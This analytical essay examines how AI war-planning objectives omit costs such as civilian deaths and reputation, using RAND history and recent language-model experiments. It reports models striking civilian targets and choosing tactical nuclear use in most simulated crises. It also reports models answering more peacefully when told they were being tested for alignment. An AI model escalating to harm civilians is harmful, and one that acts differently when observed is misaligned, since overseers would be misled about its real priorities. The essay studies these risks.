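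Where audience costs do exist, leaving them out of an objective can make a planner less likely to choose war. Suppose that A has publicly demanded half of the $100 and B's last offer is $35. War would bring A $50 on average, or $30 after subtracting its $20 cost. If A accepted B's offer, its leader would suffer a political penalty for backing down equivalent to $10. This penalty reduces the offer's value to $25, so a planner that counts it would choose war, while one that leaves it out would accept the offer.

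| What A's planner counts | Accepting | Fighting | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| War's cost and the penalty | $25 | $30 | Fight |
| War's cost only | $35 | $30 | Accept |
| The penalty only | $25 | $50 | Fight |
| Neither | $35 | $50 | Fight |

The country itself loses nothing when its leader is embarrassed, so accepting $35 is better for it than a war worth $30. In this case, leaving that embarrassment out of the objective protects the country from its leader's interests, but only because the planner still counts the cost of the war. If the objective leaves out both, the planner recommends fighting anyway.

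Omitting the penalty also has a less welcome effect, because the planner would threaten more often and retreat more readily. Suppose a threat has a 40 per cent chance of winning A another $10, and A will back down if it fails. A planner that counts the $10 penalty values the threat at $4 − $6 = −$2 and advises against it. A planner that omits the penalty values the threat at $4 and recommends it. Its threats would soon have little credibility, and each one would risk the other side misreading the situation and striking first.

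Ordinary political costs, such as lost votes over casualties, taxes or conscription, instead give leaders a reason to avoid war. If an objective omits them, the planner ranks long, unpopular campaigns higher, especially ones that call up reservists or run past an election. A designer who puts all political costs into a single term therefore combines a reason to avoid war with a reason not to back out of one.

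### Reputational costs

A state can lose two kinds of reputation by its conduct in a war. One is its reputation for resolve, meaning other states' belief that it will carry out its threats and defend its allies. Fear of losing this reputation is a reason to fight. The other is its reputation for decency and restraint, which it damages by fighting a war that others condemn, so concern for this reputation is a reason to hold back.

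Governments have often invoked resolve. President George W. Bush argued that a quick exit from Iraq would confirm Osama bin Laden's theory that a steady trickle of casualties could defeat the United States. Scholars disagree about whether adversaries reason like this. Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, argued that states tend to attribute a rival's retreat to its circumstances rather than to a lack of resolve. Press (2005), in *Calculating Credibility*, studied crises before the Second World War and over Berlin and Cuba. He found that leaders judged a threat's credibility by the rival's current military power and interests and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before.

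Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, object that studies of crises miss the stage at which reputation matters most, because states that seem resolute may rarely be challenged in the first place. Using statistics on disputes between states, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Their evidence covers many more cases than studies of crises do, but a country that has backed down may simply be weak, and statistical controls for weakness are imperfect. Past conduct probably has some effect on credibility, but there is much less support for the idea that one retreat ruins it.

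The effects of international condemnation are easier to observe. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the share of Indonesians with a favourable view of the United States fell from 61 to 15 per cent within about a year, according to the Pew Research Center. Turkey's parliament had already refused to let American troops invade from Turkish soil, which deprived the United States of its northern front. Approval from abroad also affects opinion at home. Chapman and Reiter found in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (2004) that a president's approval rating rises by up to nine points more in a dispute when the Council supports the American position.

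None of this stopped the invasion. Condemnation seems to make a war harder to wage more reliably than it prevents one, and it matters most to a government that needs other countries' bases, troops or votes. A planner that omits condemnation would give higher rankings to plans that do without allies, cross neutral airspace or use weapons that most countries have banned, such as cluster munitions. A planner that omits only the reputation for resolve would be more likely to recommend withdrawing from a failing campaign or conceding a minor dispute. It would also be more likely to recommend abandoning an ally, which might encourage another attack.

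A penalty for looking weak is easy to misapply, because fighting on may only postpone it. Suppose a siege of the port is going badly. Continuing would cost another 50 points and has a 30 per cent chance of winning the port, which is worth 100 points, so it scores 30 − 50 = −20, while withdrawing scores zero. If a designer adds a 30-point penalty for defeat, withdrawing scores −30. Continuing still has a 70 per cent chance of ending in defeat, so its score falls by 21 points to −41, and withdrawal remains the better plan. A planner that applied the penalty only to withdrawal would score continuing at −20 and withdrawing at −30, and would wrongly recommend continuing.

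Mueller argues that almost any American exit from Iraq would have encouraged the militants, because they would have claimed credit for it whenever it happened. A cost that is the same under every available plan cannot affect how the plans rank against each other.

If the penalty for withdrawing is large enough, even a correct calculation favours fighting on. With a penalty of 80 points, withdrawing scores −80 and continuing scores −76. If the siege would also bring international condemnation worth 10 points, continuing falls to −86 and withdrawing is better again. The recommendation therefore depends on the sizes of the penalty and the condemnation, which nobody can measure well, and an objective that included only one of them could be further from the state's real interests than one that included neither.

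## How do costs come to be left out of an objective?

Designers can easily leave a cost out of an objective when it is hard to measure, such as damage to a state's reputation. They may also leave out a cost because it falls on another office, arises after the plan ends or never occurs in the simulator. They may expect rules or human approval to handle it, or they may want a narrow objective. Military analysts faced most of these problems decades before AI war planners existed.

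### Costs that are hard to measure

In 1949, shortly after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the US Air Force asked the think tank RAND to design a first strike on Soviet targets. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) describes how the analysts looked for the mix of bombs and bombers that would do the most damage for a fixed sum of money and a fixed supply of bomb material. After comparing more than 400,000 combinations, they recommended sending a large number of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys without nuclear weapons. Soviet defences would shoot down many of the planes, but enough would get through.

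RAND's analysts had given the crews' lives zero weight. Air Force leaders, many of them former pilots, were furious. They also wanted newer jets, and the omission had helped the cheap propeller planes come out ahead. Banzhaf told Marketplace (2019) that when the Air Force asked whether RAND had thought about the crews, the analysts answered that they hadn't known how to put a number on the crews' lives.

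RAND's analysts could count deaths, however. Banzhaf notes that they also ran three alternative models, one of which minimised the lives lost per unit of damage. They apparently had no rate for trading lives against money and damage, so they kept lives out of the main calculation.

According to Banzhaf, the RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that planners could find such a rate by valuing a loss at the most the Air Force would give up to prevent it. Suppose training a replacement airman costs $10,000, but the Air Force would rather lose $15,000 of equipment than lose the man. Using the training cost alone would undervalue the airman's life by at least a third.

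Economists later developed this idea into the value of a statistical life, the amount people would pay for a small reduction in risk divided by the size of the reduction. If each of a million people would pay $20 to lower their risk of death by one in 500,000, together they would pay $20 million to prevent two deaths, or $10 million per life. Governments now use such figures to assess road safety and air pollution rules, so the difficulty of pricing lives is a weaker excuse for leaving them out than it was in 1950. But the method measures what people would pay for their own safety, so it doesn't show how much a state should give up to spare foreign civilians or how to value reputation.

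Edward Barlow, who led RAND's next large study, admitted that factors analysts cannot yet quantify "tend to be omitted from serious consideration." Analysts may also substitute something easier to count. In Vietnam, where holding territory meant little, the American military measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recounts that units exaggerated enemy losses and played down their own, and that the totals showed little about the Viet Cong's determination. Douglas Kinnard, a general who later wrote a history of the war's commanders, found that only 2 per cent of them thought the body count an effective measure of success. The Pentagon nevertheless used insurgent body counts again in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to the writer Jon Krakauer, whom Gallitelli cites.

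If an AI war planner earned points for enemy deaths and its count did not separate dead fighters from dead villagers, it would gain points for killing villagers too.

### Costs that fall on another office

Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economists, complained in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953) that analysts usually chose the first plausible measure of success that came to mind. He warned that calculating with the wrong measure amounts to answering the wrong question.

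The structure of large organisations makes this mistake more likely. No leader can take every decision, so each department optimises its own part of the work, which Hitch called sub-optimisation. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, gives the example of a delivery department that looks for the cheapest way to ship machine parts. The department notices its own costs but can easily overlook the higher freight bills its choice causes elsewhere in the firm. McKean compares this to a factory that burns soft coal and leaves its neighbours with higher laundry bills.

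A military command is in a similar position to the delivery department. Dead soldiers and spent munitions weaken the command itself, but the finance ministry has to deal with the debt, diplomats with the offended allies, and elected leaders with the lost votes. If the command buys an AI war planner and writes its objective, the first costs the command includes will probably be those it bears itself.

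One remedy is to charge the office that causes a cost. McKean describes how the US Navy sold clothing, printing and sea transport to military units instead of handing them out free, so that the units would take the expense into account. This works only if the price leads the units to choose what their superiors would want. Buying uniforms from an allowance gives soldiers a reason to look after them, but soldiers might choose badly if they had to buy their own rifles and grenades.

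A foreign ministry could set a penalty, in points, for crossing a neutral country's airspace, and the command could add it to the planner's objective. If the penalty was too low, the planner would cross too readily, and if it was too high, the planner would reject routes that were worth the diplomatic trouble. The ministry would also have to put a number on something that diplomats usually prefer to leave vague.

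### Costs that the model never reaches

RAND's bomber study had another fault that made crews look worthless. It assumed the United States would have time for only one strike, so a crew that came home had no further use in the model. RAND's hurried follow-up study allowed for several strikes. That change alone would give a planner a reason to bring crews back, but only those needed for later raids.

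A war game that RAND's mathematicians designed in the mid-1950s also stopped too early. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) describes it from the archives. The players jointly managed 19 countries, trading goods, forming alliances and moving forces, and they went to nuclear war several times. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union used hydrogen bombs among their first moves, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied them both. The final game covered about two years and ended when atomic war broke out, so the players never dealt with the aftermath.

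The rules also expressed the damage as fixed percentages. Depending on the kind of attack, a hydrogen bomb destroyed between 30 and 60 per cent of a country's capital and killed between 15 and 40 per cent of its population. If a country suffered several attacks in one year, only the largest losses applied. A second attack of the same severity that year therefore caused no further deaths, and a planner that learned from these rules would treat it as harmless.

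RAND's social scientists thought the design ridiculous and built their own game. Regional specialists played the governments, referees reported how foreign publics reacted, and a separate team introduced events such as famines and the deaths of leaders. The social scientists ran this game four times in 1955 and 1956, and it never went nuclear. The longer rounds took about a month. One of the social scientists, W. P. Davison, recalled that players felt a "crushing responsibility" and became much more cautious than they were in their publications.

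Emery attributes the difference to the second game's realism, which made players feel the consequences of their decisions. This is plausible, but the two games also differed in their players, rules and length. Emery concedes that the players of the mathematicians' game may not have taken it seriously, or may have been pushing it to its limits. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from missing costs.

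Later writers have also claimed more than the episode supports. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites Emery as showing that nuclear use rose when the American military replaced human players with computer models, but people played both of the games that Emery compares. Olaf Helmer, one of the mathematicians, wanted the players to behave like "an analogue computer", but RAND developed machine-controlled players only around 1982 (Levin and Builder, 1982, *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*). The games are evidence about how a simplified model affects people, but not direct evidence about automated planners.

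A simulator's gaps might matter more to a machine than to people. The specialists in the social scientists' game could worry about huge casualties in Europe whether or not a rule told them to. A planner that learns only from a simulator has no outside knowledge of such harms. If the simulator contains no civilians, no plan tested in it will show civilian deaths.

People may also weigh costs that they never write down. MIT adopted the social scientists' format, and players used nuclear weapons in only two of 26 games held there between 1958 and 1972. Yet the political scientist Reid Pauly, whose research Emery discusses, found that the experienced officials and strategists who played rarely argued that nuclear weapons were immoral. They talked about deterrence, practicality and reputation. A designer who based an objective on the minutes of those games would find a lot about reputation with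 allies but very little about the people who would be killed.

Designers who know the subject are more likely to notice when a cost is missing. Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, studied reinforcement learning for routing aircraft through enemy air defences. They warn that developers unfamiliar with mission planning may not recognise undesirable behaviour, and so may fail to write a suitable reward function. They recommend training AI specialists who understand military planning. Such specialists would probably notice if the planner ignored fuel or missile batteries, but they might not notice if it ignored the effects of a power failure on a hospital.

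### Costs left to rules and human approval

A designer may leave civilian deaths out of the score because a rule already limits them. Suppose that a planner may propose any strike expected to kill up to 20 civilians, and that anything deadlier needs a senior officer's approval. Like any constraint, this threshold doesn't affect the scores of strikes that fall within it, so the planner scores a strike expected to kill two civilians the same as an equally effective one expected to kill 20.

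A limit on how many civilians each strike may kill without approval does not limit the total. Fifty strikes that kill 20 people each would cause 1,000 deaths without breaking the rule. The limit may even lead the planner to cause extra deaths. If a single strike on a depot would kill 30 civilians and need approval, while two smaller strikes would kill 18 each, the planner can avoid the delay by choosing the smaller strikes, which kill six more people. Forecast errors make this worse, because a planner that searches for strikes just under the limit will tend to find those whose death tolls it has underestimated.

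A limit on deaths in the whole campaign would remove the advantage of splitting strikes. If the planner predicted that it would reach the limit, it would avoid deaths in one place so that it could strike elsewhere, and each death would in effect count against a plan. If it predicted a total well below the limit, deaths would again not count.

*Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (Hitch, 1956) gives a more general reason to distrust this approach. If a navy judged its convoy escorts by their chance of stopping submarines from getting through, it could do best by keeping every ship in harbour. If a rule forbade that, it would do best by crowding the escorts so densely around a few convoys that little shipping crossed the Atlantic. Another rule might prevent that too, but Hitch advises analysts to beware of any measure that needs one constraint after another to avoid absurd results. An AI war planner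 that maximises only mission success, subject to a growing list of forbidden acts, relies on such a measure.

Human approval can serve as a similar excuse. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) draws on experience as a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where staff used language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to help plan a campaign. Denzel argues that no analysis can reveal which of several competing aims matters most, so a commander has to decide. Staffs agree that judgement cannot be automated, but Denzel has seen them treat a coherent recommendation from an AI system as a decision. The acknowledgement then works "less as a constraint than as a permission structure." This is one officer's observation, but it suggests how a cost could go unweighed. A designer may leave it out expecting the commander to weigh it, while the commander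 assumes that the AI planner already has.

### Costs left out on purpose

Designers sometimes leave a cost out deliberately. In the social scientists' game at RAND, the American team did not have to give special attention to domestic politics, because the designers wanted to test a wide range of strategies. This was a sensible way to explore ideas, but it meant that a strategy could do well in the game even if no president could have sustained it.

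Narrow objectives can also be defended on the principle that military planners serve political aims set by others and should not decide how many lives a port is worth. RAND's economists took a version of this position after the bomber study. For each level of spending, an analyst would find the plan that lost the fewest lives. These plans form an efficient frontier, on which saving more lives always costs more money, and the Air Force could then choose a point on it. According to Banzhaf, Hitch and McKean still recommended this method in 1960 because they thought that no single figure for the value of a life was valid in general.

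The method justifies leaving deaths out of the score, but it still requires the planner to forecast them and to keep the less deadly plans on the list. In the earlier example, one plan kills 200 people and has five variants, each adding one more wave of bombardment than the last, which doubles the deaths and improves the odds of success. If those six plans are the only ones available, all of them lie on the frontier. But if the planner ranks them by their chance of success and gives the commander only the top three, the commander sees plans that kill 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 people. The planner has discarded the plans that kill 200 and 400 people, which are the two best by the state's full objective, before anyone with the authority to weigh deaths has seen them.

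A frontier also becomes unmanageable as the number of costs grows. Suppose a planner scores 100 plans, and each plan's scores on different measures are unrelated. If the only measures are success and deaths, on average about five plans will be efficient, meaning no other plan beats them on every measure. With success and all five kinds of cost, about 59 will be. Real costs tend to rise and fall together, which would shorten the list, but a commander in a hurry would probably still want somebody to rank the plans on it.

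Ranking requires weights, and the RAND economists disagreed about who should supply them. In 1951 Armen Alchian and five colleagues, including Hitch, pointed out that any choice the Air Force made would imply an exchange rate between lives and dollars. They thought designers should learn this rate as early as possible and build it into their work, but doubted that this was possible for the bombers.

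Hitch later put more of the responsibility on analysts. The 1956 comment treats it as a fallacy to let the customer choose the measure of success, and Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, warns against expecting an outside authority to settle the objective. McKean likewise told analysts that nobody would hand them the right criteria.

If leaders never state how much weight a planner should give to a life, and designers decline to propose a weight, the planner will use zero, even though nobody chose that value. This weakens the designers' defence that others set the aims. Elected leaders do have a better claim than software engineers to decide what a life is worth, so it seems better for designers to propose explicit weights and for leaders to approve or change them.

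### What published planning systems count

The table shows which costs the RAND study and five more recent systems and tests count, as far as their developers have disclosed it.

| System or test | Own casualties | Civilian harm | Economic damage | Domestic political and reputational costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND bomber study, main model (1950) | Weight 0 | Weight 0 | Fixed budget | Weight 0 |
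| COA-GPT (2024) | −10 per friendly unit lost | No term | No term | No term |
| War game briefing used by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) | First priority | Not listed | Damage to own ships is the second priority | Not listed |
| Air Force trial at Nellis (2025) | No weight reported | No weight reported | Limits such as fuel | No weight reported |
| Vidra and colleagues' benchmark (2026) | Only if included in "cost" (−0.3) or "risk" (−0.2) | Same | Same | Same |
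| Thunderforge (2026) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Some logistics trade-offs, weight not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The only cost with its own numerical weight is the loss of friendly units in COA-GPT. None of the six has a separate published term for civilian harm. The sample is small and uneven, but it fits McKean's account of offices that count mainly the costs they bear themselves.

A written objective can list costs without specifying how to trade one against another, as the war game briefing does. Lamparth and colleagues presented a fictional crisis near Taiwan to 107 national security experts and, separately, to language models that simulated teams of such players. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, to limit damage to an aircraft carrier and its escorts, and to avoid escalation with China. The list omitted the crews of the Chinese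 militia boats facing the Americans. If a planner followed the order strictly, even a tiny reduction in the risk to American service members would outweigh any increase in the risk of war.

When Lamparth and colleagues added these priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 chose to fire on the Chinese vessels about 17 more times per 100 games. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it gave fewer orders to hold fire. Both models are now old, but the result still illustrates the danger of naming a state's own losses first and leaving out the other side's.

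It would be unfair to judge a research reward function as if an army had fielded it. A simple score makes experiments such as COA-GPT and the benchmark by Vidra and colleagues easier to repeat. Nobody has shown that a military command uses either formula to choose real operations.

Research designs spread, however. The social scientists' game moved from RAND to MIT and the State Department within a few years. Hitch observed in 1956 that analysts spent far more effort on their mathematical models than on their measures of success, even though the results depended more on the measures. If developers still work this way, a placeholder from an experiment could end up in a fielded planner because nobody was responsible for replacing it. An armed force could reduce that risk by requiring developers to list every cost in a planner's objective, and its weight, before the planner enters service.

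## Do current AI models weigh these costs?

If a planner runs on a language model and its designers give a cost no weight, the weight it gets depends on the model's own tendencies. Researchers have studied those tendencies by asking models whether to start a war, which targets to strike and how far to escalate a nuclear crisis. Nearly all of these tests use general-purpose models rather than military products. The results suggest that models count the harms of war when a question lists them, but that the weights vary a good deal with the model and the wording of the task.

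### Trading costs against the odds of victory

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) cast GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the leader of a nuclear-armed power and asked it to score a proposed invasion from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely invade). The five scenarios resembled recent wars and crises: a pre-emptive war, a humanitarian intervention, a war over a sphere of influence, an attack on a breakaway island and the defence of a partner. Each scenario included forecasts of seven factors with two possible values each, making 128 combinations per scenario and 640 in all. Chupilkin ran each combination 100 times.

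| Factor | Low value | High value | Change in score from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |
| Own military deaths, first month | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic shock | 2% of GDP or less | 5% of GDP or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country, first month | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
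| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |

The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. Condemnation, military deaths, economic shock and civilian deaths each lowered the score. Raising all four together lowered it by only about 29 points, slightly more than high domestic support alone raised it.

Chupilkin groups domestic support with the chance of victory as a driver of war. But low support is also a domestic political cost, and on that view the model responded strongly to one of the five costs. A percentage point of public support counted for slightly more than a percentage point of the chance of victory. This would be a worrying trait in a planner, because a government can raise support for a war through propaganda without making the war less destructive.

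The other costs also had a larger effect on the model's scores when support was high. Heavy military losses then lowered the score by 10.4 points, compared with 4.8 when support was low. This is most likely because low support had already pushed the score close to the bottom of the scale, so the other costs couldn't lower it much further.

Chupilkin finds it concerning that civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the four. The choice of values probably explains part of this, because the two figures for military deaths differ by a factor of ten and the two for civilian deaths only by a factor of two. If the model assumed the smallest differences that the wording allows, 9,000 more military deaths produced a drop of 7.6 points, or about 0.8 per thousand, while 5,000 more civilian deaths produced a drop of 5.7 points, or 1.1 per thousand. The model would then have given a foreign civilian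 slightly more weight than one of its own soldiers, unlike many of the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's surveys. On the same assumption, 5,000 more civilian deaths offset a chance of victory about ten percentage points higher. The experiment has no benchmark for judging whether that is too little or too much.

Every version of the question listed every cost, so the results show only how heavily a model weighs a cost it reads about. They don't show what it does when a briefing omits one.

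Chupilkin repeated the sphere-of-influence scenario with four other models and calls the results "remarkably consistent", which seems too strong. Only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave both victory and domestic support more weight than any cost. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku gave international condemnation more weight than either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's willingness to invade fell when victory was likely and rose 19 points when the window of opportunity was closing, the motive behind preventive war. Average willingness to invade ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so two planners built on different models could have disagreed about almost every war.

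### Newer models and the effect of being tested

All five models are now old. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, put a shorter question to 20 newer ones from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The question described a full-scale war to force another government to change a policy. It gave the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, each as "low" or "high", and left out foreign reactions. Half the runs began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values".

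The extra sentence lowered the average willingness to start the war from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. Scores fell for all 20 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 27 to almost zero. The table shows each factor's effect on the answers in standard deviations, to account for the narrower spread of scores with the extra sentence.

| Factor | Ordinary question | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
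| Chance of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the extra sentence, the models gave civilian deaths the second most weight, after the chance of success and well ahead of domestic support. This may be because newer models give civilian deaths more weight, because the question now contrasted "low" with "high" deaths, which is starker than 5,000 with 10,000, or both. The two experiments therefore cannot show whether the models improved.

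With the extra sentence, civilian deaths became the most important factor for 12 of the 20 models, up from three, mostly because the chance of success and domestic support lost influence. The weight on civilian deaths rose too little to distinguish from no change, and the weights on military deaths and economic cost fell by more than half. The models became more peaceful by giving less weight to the reasons for war, without giving more weight to its costs overall.

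An armed force that ran an openly labelled safety test could therefore conclude that its planner gives the most weight to civilian harm, and then field a system that ranks wars mainly by their odds of success. Chupilkin recommends testing models both with and without such labels. The experiment does not show that any model deliberately deceived its testers.

### Choosing targets

A model that tends to avoid starting wars might still attack with little regard for civilians once a war is under way. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) simulated air wars among six fictional countries, with one model playing all six for 14 days. Each country could send messages and take up to three actions a day from a menu of 30. The menu included peace talks, sanctions, five strikes on military targets, five on purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five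 on "dual-use" targets such as power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall instructed the models to treat their decisions as having real consequences for human lives, but did not specify how much weight to give a life.

Three models each played 30 simulations. Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. Each simulation involved 252 choices, with six countries each taking three actions a day for 14 days. A player choosing at random would hit civilian targets more than 40 times per simulation, while Llama averaged 3.5 times, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 0.9. All three models clearly avoided civilian targets, though not reliably. They avoided dual-use targets much less, striking them 15 to 17 times per simulation.

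Civilian strikes also became more common as the war went on. Across the simulations, they occurred on 2.5 per cent of the first four days and 25 per cent of the last five. Retaliation could explain this. So could the models' knowledge of when the simulation would end, since a player has little reason to worry about consequences after the last day.

Drinkall cautions that half the options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that there was no human comparison. The differences between models still matter for procurement. Scale AI built Defense Llama, a tool for drafting courses of action, by retraining Llama 3, a close relative of the model that hit civilians most often. Retraining may have increased or reduced that tendency, and Drinkall tested only the public models.

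Later large models seem to follow the laws of war more closely. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 90 per cent on both compliance measures in *WARBENCH*, while three small models designed for light hardware scored below 40 per cent. Small models like these often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without recognising that the law protects them. How often a model refused military questions was a poor predictor of how lawfully it behaved when it did answer. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but had lower compliance scores.

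### A nuclear game that counts only territory

The most alarming results come from simulated crises between nuclear powers. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each run a world of eight countries. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

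Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, staged 21 games in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. The first figure may be somewhat too high because it counts every move rated 450 or more on Payne's escalation scale, including two, rated 850 and 950, that are threats to fire strategic weapons. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when random accidents in the game escalated its moves beyond what it had chosen.

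The rules help explain these results. Each turn, both sides secretly choose one of 30 moves, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, though strategic threats carry less weight until somebody has used a nuclear weapon. A side wins outright if its lead reaches five points. Otherwise, whichever side is ahead when time runs out wins. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, and if both use tactical nuclear weapons, each loses about 23 per cent of its conventional strength that turn. But no rule that Payne describes deducts points for dead civilians, ruined cities or economic damage, and the lost forces matter only for later moves.

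The argument for restraint barely applies under these rules, because a model that played only to win would have no reason to spare a city. Destruction lowers neither side's score, and any territory one side gains the other loses, so no settlement would give both sides a higher score than fighting.

The scenarios add costs for not fighting. In one, allies will defect if the player appears weak. In another, whoever holds more territory after 15 turns takes an entire mineral concession, so it cannot be divided. In a third, the player is warned that failing to strike first means certain destruction. Each of these pressures can push a state towards fighting even if it counts the costs of war.

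None of the models chose any of the eight moves that involved a concession. Even so, they did not simply maximise their scores. Claude threatened strategic nuclear attack in 64 per cent of its games but never launched one. This resembles a constraint more than a cost term, since Claude used almost every option short of such an attack. When GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical strikes, it planned to avoid population centres, although this earned it no credit under the rules. Gemini, by contrast, threatened to launch against population centres.

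GPT-5.2's restraint also depended on the scenario. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost to both other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. On the final turn of the contest over minerals, it called nuclear use extremely dangerous but reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It gave more weight to avoiding defeat than to the dangers. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the change.

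### Where does the escalation come from?

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got very different results from a similar crisis. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they gave AI players control of Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own agendas and described their moves freely. They staged some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear war.

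That objective specifies an aim but no cost of reaching it, much like an instruction that rewards a planner only for mission success. League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games comes from the objectives rather than from the models. They stress that their evidence is limited because they ran each version only a few times. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in that the first two versions assigned no goals and players could make any move instead of choosing from a menu.

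They propose running one scenario a few hundred times on one fixed version of one model, varying whether the players choose from a menu and whether the game assigns them a goal. This would separate the effect of the menu from that of the goal, but it wouldn't show whether the goal's effect comes from having any goal or from having one that leaves out costs. A further condition could test this, for example by telling Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms while keeping deaths on both sides low.

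Other writers blame the training text. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, argue that it contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and comparatively little about de-escalation. Payne puts more emphasis on the models themselves, including how developers train them to give answers that people rate highly.

GPT-5.2 also took part in a test that had no game to win. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 76 escalation scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one of five responses, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers.

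The contrast with Payne's 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because Payne counts games and Jensen and colleagues count answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or roughly 31 moves between the two players. If each move independently had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear, 47 per cent of games that long would include nuclear use. To reach 95 per cent, the chance would have to be about 9 per cent per move. So the models in Payne's games were probably several times more likely to choose nuclear weapons than the models that only gave advice. The contest for territory may well be the reason, but the scenarios, most of the models and the random accidents also differed.

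The objective cannot fully explain the models' behaviour, because models with the same objective behaved differently. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, even though one of them was slowly losing. Jensen and colleagues also found differences between models that answered identical questions. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

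These differences presumably come from training, though perhaps not from the text that Panda and Reddie have in mind. Large models learn from many of the same books and websites, so that text would more easily explain a habit they share than a difference between them. Payne suspects that later training on human ratings taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation until defeat seemed certain, but outsiders cannot check this without details of how OpenAI trained it.

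The evidence for the influence of text is better when the task stays the same and only its associations change. Jensen and colleagues placed different countries in otherwise identical scenarios, and the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea but only 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real policy differences that the models had read about. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) changed only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. A planner that repeats history this way could repeat a commander's disregard for losses along with the plan.

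The rules of a game also affect how models play. In *Age of LLM* (2026), pairs of models fought each other in a strategy game. Under the early rules, which made conventional conquest harder, all 18 matches ended in a nuclear victory. Under later versions, 28 of 36 matches (78 per cent) did. Conventional victories took 12 turns on average, compared with 19 for nuclear ones, so the models may still have favoured nuclear weapons more than the rules required. Alternatively, they may have lacked the skill for a ground attack.

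The list of options offered to a model seems to have a smaller effect. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all their nuclear topics, the models then mostly proposed alternatives close to an option already on the list. Of the 12 proposals that departed from a model's usual answer, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. In Payne's games, models made no concessions even though eight peaceful options were available, so a lack of such options cannot explain the result. The scoring is a better explanation, because a player that concedes gives up territory unless its opponent does the same.

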